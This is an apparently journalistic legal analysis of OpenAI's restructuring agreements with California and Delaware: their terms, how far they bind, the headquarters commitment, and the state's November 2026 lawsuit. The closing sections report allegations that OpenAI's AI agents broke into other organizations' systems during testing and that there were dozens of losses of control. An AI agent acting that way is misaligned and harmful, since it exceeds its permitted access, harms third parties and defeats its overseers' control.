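The numbered terms are weaker than the recitals on growth and hiring in California. Paragraph 1 mentions growth only in the statement that OpenAI "is now able to expand its footprint in California", which describes an opportunity rather than an obligation. The PBC could lay off 1,000 Californians in 2027 and hire 1,000 Texans without breaching a numbered term, although this would contradict the recital about hiring.

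If OpenAI kept only a small office in San Francisco and called it the headquarters, California could still cite the recitals as evidence that both sides had expected a large and growing operation.

### The charitable assets

Paragraph 6 states that the Foundation "operates and holds charitable assets in California, which benefit the People of California". The only duty in the paragraph does not mention California. It requires the Foundation's board to make sure that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose in accordance with its certificate.

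The first sentence is useful to the state for a different reason: it closely follows the wording of California's charity-supervision law on out-of-state nonprofits. During the review, OpenAI's lawyers had left open how far Bonta's authority extended, but after signing paragraph 6, the company can hardly deny the facts on which that authority depends.

The memorandum also largely avoids a dispute over the internal affairs doctrine by accepting that Delaware law defines the directors' duties. Under that doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relationship between the company and its directors.

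California law also requires a charity to use its assets for the purpose for which it received them. *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 California case about a college that planned to stop teaching osteopathy and train conventional doctors instead, helped to establish this rule, and the April 2025 petition published by the San Francisco Foundation relies on the case. The rule doesn't limit where a charity uses its assets. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose covers all of humanity, so it can lawfully spend money outside California, in Kenya for example.

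Most of the Foundation's wealth is PBC stock, which has no obvious physical location. Delaware's corporation law treats ownership of a Delaware company's shares as located in Delaware for the purposes of Delaware courts. California's claim that the Foundation holds the shares in California therefore depends mainly on the Foundation being there. If the Foundation left, California would have to rely more on the Foundation's other activities in the state, such as grants. The petition also argues that OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California, which would still apply if the Foundation moved.

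An earlier California case involved a stronger local commitment. CalMatters reports that Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation. Both work mainly for Californians. But Blue Cross was a California charity, and a rule reserving OpenAI's money for one state would have fitted badly with a mission that covers everyone.

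### When would the Foundation have to give notice?

Paragraph 19(d) requires notice before the Foundation consents to "the relocation of the headquarters of the NFP or PBC outside of California". The Foundation's board would have to approve moving the Foundation's own headquarters, so notice would be due at least 21 days before the vote.

A move by the PBC isn't one of the six decisions in paragraph 7. On a literal reading, the PBC's board could vote to leave California without anyone having to notify the state, which might learn about the move from a public announcement.

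California could argue that paragraph 19(d) implies a right of consent, because the parties would not have required notice of a consent that nobody needed. But paragraph 7 lists six rights in detail, and under paragraph 25 the memorandum contains all of the agreed terms, so a court might be reluctant to add a seventh. California could also rely on another document, such as the PBC's bylaws, if it gives the Foundation this right, but nothing public confirms that one does.

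The state could also argue that the Foundation consents to a move if it knows about the plan and lets it go ahead. The Foundation would know, because nine of its eleven directors are on the PBC's board, and it can replace the PBC's directors at any time if it objects. Under that argument, the notice would be due before the PBC's board took its final vote.

A court would probably accept one of these arguments, because otherwise the words "or PBC" would have almost no effect. OpenAI could remove the doubt by agreeing that the PBC will ask for the Foundation's written consent before any move.

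### A move to Texas

Suppose that in 2028 the PBC's managers propose moving the headquarters to Austin. Altman and 300 senior staff would go, while thousands of engineers would stay in San Francisco. The managers expect to save $200 million a year.

The PBC's directors could consider the savings from the move, since an office's location is not normally a safety issue. But if the managers also wanted to avoid California's supervision of their safety work, the move would arguably become a safety issue, and the directors could consider only the mission.

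If the Foundation's board then considered the move, the savings would matter only if they helped the mission. The directors would also have to consider that the Foundation promised California, in paragraph 1, that the PBC's headquarters would be in the state. They would find it hard to explain why the mission required a move to Austin when most of the researchers were staying in California.

A cautious company would give notice of a move even if it doubted that it had to. California would then have three weeks to negotiate or to ask the San Francisco court to enforce paragraph 1. The state would argue that no director's duty required the move, and OpenAI would reply that its directors had judged the move to be in the company's interest. If OpenAI gave no notice, the state could also claim a breach of paragraph 19, and the secrecy would make the move look like an attempt to escape supervision.

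A move would not release OpenAI from its other commitments. The table compares a move by the PBC alone with a move by both organizations.

| | Only the PBC moves to Texas | Both move to Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to California | Unclear | Required for the Foundation's move; unclear for the PBC's |
| The memorandum | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| California's charity law | Still covers the Foundation | Covers the Foundation if it still does business or holds assets in California |
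| Delaware's authority over the Foundation | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Delaware's authority would not change because both organizations would still be Delaware corporations. Reincorporating in another state is a separate step. If the PBC became a Texas corporation, it would have to replace the Delaware certificate that contains its mission and the Class N rights, so it would almost certainly need the Foundation's approval.

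### Why location mattered to both sides

Seven weeks before the memorandum, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California. SFist (2025) describes this as a "last-ditch" option for saving the restructuring. According to The Decoder, the executives discussed it in case the state created regulatory obstacles, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the new structure.

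Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Journal's unnamed sources. Bisnow reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told the San Francisco Chronicle the company was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave". This does not rule out the discussions, so both accounts could be true.

Leaving would probably not have ended Bonta's investigation. OpenAI would still have done business in California, and a sudden departure might have encouraged him to sue. Leaving also would not have affected Delaware's review, which depended on where OpenAI was incorporated. The threat to leave was more useful to OpenAI politically than legally, because few governors or attorneys general want to be blamed for driving away a large employer.

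California also had tax revenue at stake. CalMatters notes that the AI boom had brought a surge of tax revenue from large technology companies. A share offering could bring much more, because California taxes investment gains as ordinary income, at rates up to 13.3%. If employees living in the state made $10 billion by selling OpenAI shares and paid an average of 10%, California would receive $1 billion. The state could lose some of that if employees moved away, even if the headquarters stayed.

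The petitioners valued OpenAI's charitable assets at up to $300 billion in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. An attorney general is in a stronger position to supervise a charity of that size if its directors, staff and records are nearby.

The commitment was a small concession if OpenAI really had no plans to leave, and it gave Bonta a response to the Journal's story. It mattered less to critics of the restructuring. Location was not among the eight features of the old and new structures that Not For Private Gain compared in November 2025.

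### Offices and operations since the deal

Public filings show no change of address. The OpenAI Foundation's 2024 tax return, filed under its new name, lists 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form signed in January, lists the same address for OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the group's operating companies.

OpenAI has also rented much more space in the state. According to Bisnow, it had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices by September 2025. In February 2026 it took a ten-year lease on a campus in Mountain View, near Google. News Anyway's *OpenAI’s Next Move* (2026) gives the size as both 439,000 and 449,000 square feet, with room for up to 2,200 workers. In November OpenAI leased another 115,000 square feet in downtown San Francisco for its hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive, according to *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture*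 (Maxwell, 2026). The two leases add about 70% to the 2025 figure, which fits the recital about expanding offices.

OpenAI's largest physical projects are outside California. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, which will build and run a one-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI controls the design. Business Today's *OpenAI loses another executive* reports that OpenAI has also signed a lease with SB Energy for a very large data center in Ohio. Neither project conflicts with paragraph 1, because a data center is not a headquarters and the memorandum does not limit what OpenAI builds outside California.

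Research jobs are closer to what the recitals describe. ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* reports that OpenAI employs about 200 people in London and expects to open an office there in 2027 for more than 500. OpenAI plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States. The hiring recital concerns only continued job growth in California, so expanding in London doesn't contradict it.

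## How binding are the two documents?

California's memorandum is a signed agreement that the state can enforce in court, but it sets no penalty for a breach, and the PBC did not sign it. Delaware's statement records the attorney general's own position, which she took after OpenAI made commitments to her. The promises that bind OpenAI most firmly are the ones that also appear in the PBC's certificate of incorporation or in its contracts with the Foundation. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum.

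### The form of each document

The memorandum is between Bonta, acting "on behalf of the People of the State of California", and the Foundation, under its old name, OpenAI, Inc. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit, although his title was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC. In paragraph 26, both signatories declare that they have the authority to bind their side, so OpenAI could hardly argue later that Hwang had no power to commit the nonprofit.

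California's memorandum of understanding looks like a contract, although lawyers sometimes use that name for a statement of intentions with no legal force. OpenAI accepted terms in return for Bonta's agreement not to object. The terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and the last paragraphs name a court for disputes and restrict how the agreement can end.

The terms appear under the heading "Representations", which gives OpenAI some room to argue that it only had to set up the structure described, and that it finished doing so on the day of the closing. A representation is normally a statement of fact that the other side relies on, while a promise is a commitment to do something. According to the last recital, the attorney general also understands that the representations "will be implemented as part of the Recapitalization". OpenAI's argument would be plausible for the paragraph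 on the mission-only rule, which describes a provision in the PBC's certificate, but it fails for the yearly reports, quarterly meetings and annual training, none of which could have happened by the closing.

The Delaware Department of Justice lists eight commitments that it says Jennings secured "as a condition to issuing" her statement, but it does not mention a signed agreement. If OpenAI gave her the commitments in writing, a court could probably enforce them as a contract too. Otherwise, Delaware would have to argue that OpenAI obtained the state's consent by making promises and cannot now withdraw them, which is a harder case to win.

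But Jennings needs a contract less than Bonta does, because she can sue the Foundation's directors for breach of fiduciary duty even if they promised her nothing. The commitments would then be evidence of what the directors knew the mission required. She can also ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, though she would be unlikely to do so over a late report.

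A one-sided statement is also easier for the state to change. Jennings did not promise in her announcement to keep her position for any length of time, whereas Bonta made OpenAI a commitment that a judge could enforce against his office.

### The terms side by side

The table lists California's terms by paragraph number and compares them with Jennings's announcement. The announcement is a summary, so a term marked "no" may still be in the Delaware statement itself, as the terms on yearly reports and meetings are. The last column shows where else each term has legal force.

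| California's term | In Delaware's announcement? | Where else it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California (1) | No | Nowhere |
| The Foundation appoints and removes PBC directors (2) | Yes, without the condition about Class N stock | The PBC's certificate |
| Same mission for both organizations (3) | Worded differently: the mission remains "after" the deal | Both certificates |
| The OpenAI Charter (4) | Worded differently: the PBC uses its principles | Nowhere |
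| Duties of the Foundation's directors; its charitable purpose (5, 6) | No | Delaware law and the Foundation's certificate |
| Six decisions that need the Foundation's approval (7) | No | The PBC's certificate, for most of them |
| Mission-only rule on safety and security (8) | Yes | The PBC's certificate |
| The safety committee's approval right (9) | Only its power to oversee and review | A contract between the Foundation and the PBC |
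| The committee's chair (10) | Yes | Not known |
| Power to halt a release (11) | Yes | Probably the same contract |
| Reducing risks to teens and others (12) | No | General consumer-protection law |
| Staff, research and models for the Foundation (13) | Worded differently: no limit to reasonable needs | A contract between the Foundation and the PBC |
| A second Foundation-only director (14) | Worded differently: does not require a "current" director | Nowhere |
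| Independent majority and committees at the PBC (15, 16) | No | Probably the PBC's governance guidelines |
| Yearly public report (17) | No | Delaware law, every two years |
| Meetings with the state (18) | No | Nowhere |
| 21 days' notice and the state's costs (19, 20) | Worded differently: notice of "significant changes" | Nowhere |
| Training for directors on both boards (21) | No | Nowhere |

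The number of concessions depends on how you count them. Jennings listed eight. California's memorandum has 21 numbered paragraphs of terms, but paragraph 20 mostly explains how the notice in paragraph 19 works and who pays for the review. Without that paragraph the count is 20, which is the most likely source of any claim that OpenAI made 20 concessions.

The number of paragraphs is a poor measure of how much OpenAI gave up. Paragraph 5 restates duties that the Foundation's directors already had under Delaware law, and paragraph 6 describes assets the Foundation already held. The safety committee could already halt a release. But paragraph 7 alone contains six approval rights.

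### What Bonta's agreement depends on

In paragraph 22, Bonta promises that he "shall not object to the Recapitalization". The promise has three express conditions. The nonprofit's board had to approve the transaction, which it did. OpenAI must not have left out any fact material to the review. And OpenAI must not have undergone any material change that would have required it to update the information it had given the state.

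The last condition probably covers only the time between the review and the closing, because OpenAI had no reason to keep providing updates once the review was over. Without a time limit, the condition would have ended Bonta's promise within months, since OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since the closing and the company has had a major security incident.

The condition about omitted facts has no time limit. Suppose a document surfaced in 2027 showing that OpenAI's bankers had valued the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps at $300 billion, while the state had seen only an estimate of $100 billion. Bonta would no longer be bound by his promise, and he would not have to prove that anyone had lied, because an honest omission also breaks the condition. He could ask a court to undo the recapitalization, but a judge would hesitate to do that to investors who had since put in $122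 billion and done nothing wrong. The judge would more likely order the PBC to issue more shares to the Foundation.

Paragraph 28 strengthens the state's position by recording that OpenAI "asserted" its information "to be true and accurate in all material respects". The same paragraph reserves all of the attorney general's rights. This seems to contradict the promise not to object, but a court would probably give effect to both by treating the promise as an exception. Bonta can't challenge the transaction itself while the conditions hold, but he keeps all his other powers as attorney general, including supervision of the Foundation as a charity. A company that settles a case with the state usually gets a release of related claims, but OpenAI did not.

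### The closing clauses

The remaining clauses are short, and most of them help the state.

Under paragraph 23, the memorandum's terms apply only to the two parties and don't determine anyone's rights in another transaction or lawsuit. OpenAI therefore can't use the memorandum as a defense in an unrelated case, and approval of the recapitalization does not imply approval of the planned share offering. The clause also makes it very hard for outsiders such as Not For Private Gain or EyesOnOpenAI to sue OpenAI for a breach, so realistically only the attorney general can.

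Under paragraph 24 of the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accept its jurisdiction in advance. This removes an argument OpenAI could otherwise have made, that only Delaware's courts should decide how a Delaware corporation governs itself. The memorandum doesn't specify which state's law governs the agreement as a whole, but several of its terms refer to Delaware law, so a California judge might have to decide what Delaware law requires of a director.

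Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all of the agreed terms, so nothing OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta during the negotiations is a separate promise. That includes their May 2025 letter, in which they wrote that the nonprofit would remain in control. But the letter is part of the information Bonta relied on, so a false statement in it could release him from his promise not to object.

Paragraph 27 of the memorandum allows termination only with the written consent of both parties. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither a share offering nor a new attorney general would end it. But the parties don't have to tell the public or ask a judge before ending it, so a future attorney general friendly to OpenAI could agree in private to drop it. A consent decree, which is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, would have been more durable, because a judge would normally have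 to approve any change.

This clause was, in effect, an obstacle to EyesOnOpenAI when it called on Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement. In a release from the Economic Security Project, coalition member Teri Olle warned that the deal would remain "a potential liability" for OpenAI's investors until he intervened. Bonta can't rewrite the terms on his own, but he could show that OpenAI had broken them or had withheld facts, or he could offer something OpenAI wants, such as his cooperation before the share offering, in return for stricter terms. The coalition also asked him to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, which he could do without anyone's consent.

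### The missing signature

Many of the terms require action by the PBC, such as publishing the Charter, issuing reports and sending its senior staff to meetings. Yet the memorandum defines the parties as the nonprofit and the attorney general. It uses "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but a parent company's signature does not normally make its subsidiary a party to a contract. The PBC was also "newly formed" for the transaction, which closed the day after the memorandum's date.

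California has two arguments that the PBC must keep the commitments. First, a court can hold a new company to a promise its founders made on its behalf if the company then accepts the benefit, and the PBC accepted the main benefit here, a closing without a challenge from California. Second, and more simply, the Foundation promised what the PBC would do and can replace the PBC's directors if they refuse. If the PBC broke a term, the Foundation would be in breach, and a judge could order it to use its powers over the PBC.

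The second route becomes weaker if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock. The promises about reports and meetings would remain, but the Foundation could no longer make the PBC keep them. The PBC could easily have avoided this problem by signing a one-page agreement to the same terms after the closing, but nobody has announced that it did.

The certificate's terms bind the PBC directly, and under Delaware law an act that contradicts them is generally void. If the PBC's board issued a second Class N share without the Foundation's approval, the Foundation could ask the Court of Chancery to cancel the share. It would not need to prove a breach of the memorandum or involve either attorney general.

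The safety committee's approval right and the Foundation's claim to staff and technology rest on contracts between the Foundation and the PBC. Either can sue the other, but most of the Foundation's directors also govern the PBC. California isn't a party to those contracts, but if the Foundation failed to enforce them, California could sue it under the memorandum, and Delaware could sue the Foundation's directors.

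The remaining terms, marked "Nowhere" in the table (the yearly training, the meetings, the notices and the headquarters), depend entirely on whether an attorney general is willing to enforce them.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks a term?

Suppose the PBC has published no report on its mission by the summer of 2027. The memorandum has no fine for this, no deadline for correcting a breach and no independent monitor to declare one. California would have to proceed roughly as follows:

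1. The attorney general's office raises the missing report at a quarterly meeting or in a letter.
2. If the PBC still does not publish, the office sues the Foundation in San Francisco, and probably adds the PBC.
3. The office asks for an order to publish. Damages would make little sense, because nobody could say how much money Californians lost by not reading a report.
4. If the judge grants the order and OpenAI ignores it, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines.

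Until the last step, OpenAI would face only legal fees and embarrassment from the delay, but the state could probably get its report by sending a letter.

A dispute about a model release would be much harder to resolve. If the PBC released a model the committee had refused to approve, the harm might occur before any court could act. The state could ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within about a day, but only if someone told the state about the refusal. The memorandum requires notice when the committee's authority changes, but not when the PBC ignores that authority.

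California's unfair competition law partly makes up for the lack of penalties. A breach of contract alone generally does not violate it, but a misleading public statement can. If OpenAI told customers that the committee had approved every release when it had not, the state could seek a penalty for each violation.

### Musk's lawsuit

The first threat to the arrangement in 2026 came from Musk, who had been trying to stop the restructuring in federal court. His trial against OpenAI and Microsoft took place in the spring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that on April 6, weeks before the trial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to both attorneys general asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. Kwon said that Musk had repeatedly tried and failed to take control of the nonprofit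 for personal gain.

OpenAI had good reason to address the letter to those two offices. Neither state's decision not to object could stop a federal court from ruling on Musk's claims, as paragraph 23 confirms for California. If a judge had ordered OpenAI to reverse the recapitalization, most of the conditions would no longer have applied, because there would have been no PBC board to appoint and no Class N stock to hold. This might not have harmed the public, since the older structure gave the nonprofit more direct control. But the states would have lost promises that took them more than a year to negotiate, including the notices and the meetings.

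The structure was still in place in November, when California sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The trial's more lasting effect on the agreements may be the evidence it produced. Kolter's account of the delayed models, Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a grantmaker and the rule for dismissing the chief executive all became public through the case, and none came from a report under paragraph 17.

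### The subpoenas

California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. Attorney General Bonta then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Delaware's subpoena became public on November 2, when Baker reported it.

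A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony, and it does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment. The answers might show Delaware whether the safety committee knew about the warnings before the attack, which would matter to any claim against the Foundation's directors. When she announced her decision in 2025, Jennings said both offices had an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable", especially on safety.

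Both states used general investigative powers they would have had without the recapitalization. The memorandum gives California information before meetings and with each notice, but no general right to inspect OpenAI's records.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 47 days after serving its subpoena, California sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation, the PBC and up to 100 defendants the state has not yet identified. California claims that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people.

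California's central allegation is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges a wider pattern of more than 80 losses of control, of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the larger figure counts incidents the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

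California wants court orders to end the practices and the danger, the return of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. If the statement reached a million people, the penalty could be as high as $5 billion.

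The orders probably matter more than the money. A judge who found a public nuisance could require specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models, and disobeying would be contempt of court. OpenAI can argue there is nothing left to stop, because it has isolated its testing environments and added monitoring since July. The state can answer that the incidents continued after the attack. Nuisance law also now covers far more than traditional subjects such as blocked roads and polluted water. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over their past promotion of lead paint.

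### Why the memorandum is not the basis of the suit

The complaint's title cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and its opening summary does not mention the memorandum. There are good reasons for leaving the memorandum out even if Bonta thinks OpenAI has also broken its promises.

The memorandum is mostly about who governs OpenAI, and it contains no promise to keep test environments secure. The closest term is paragraph 12, under which OpenAI will continue measures to reduce risks to "teens and others" from developing and deploying AI. Hugging Face is among the "others", and the attack happened during development. But OpenAI could satisfy the wording with inadequate measures.

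The statutes also apply directly to the PBC, so the state avoids any argument over the missing signature. They provide penalties, which the memorandum does not.

Suing the Foundation is awkward for the state because any penalty would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office protects. The state will also have to show what the Foundation itself did wrong, because control alone does not normally make a parent liable for its subsidiary's conduct. If the state succeeds, the Foundation's directors will have a strong reason to watch the PBC more closely.

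The claim in the suit most closely related to the memorandum is that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is true, paragraph 18 does not seem to have produced the cooperation it was supposed to. It is less clear that OpenAI breached the paragraph, which covers information for scheduled meetings, not answers to a subpoena.

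OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about the state's priorities, but it is a weak defense to the first claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards.

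Other states have no memorandum with OpenAI but have still been able to sue it. At least eight had already done so over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, the Associated Press reports.

When California filed its case, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Six days later, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A settlement would give him another chance to bind the company, this time with the PBC's signature, stated penalties and a judge's approval.
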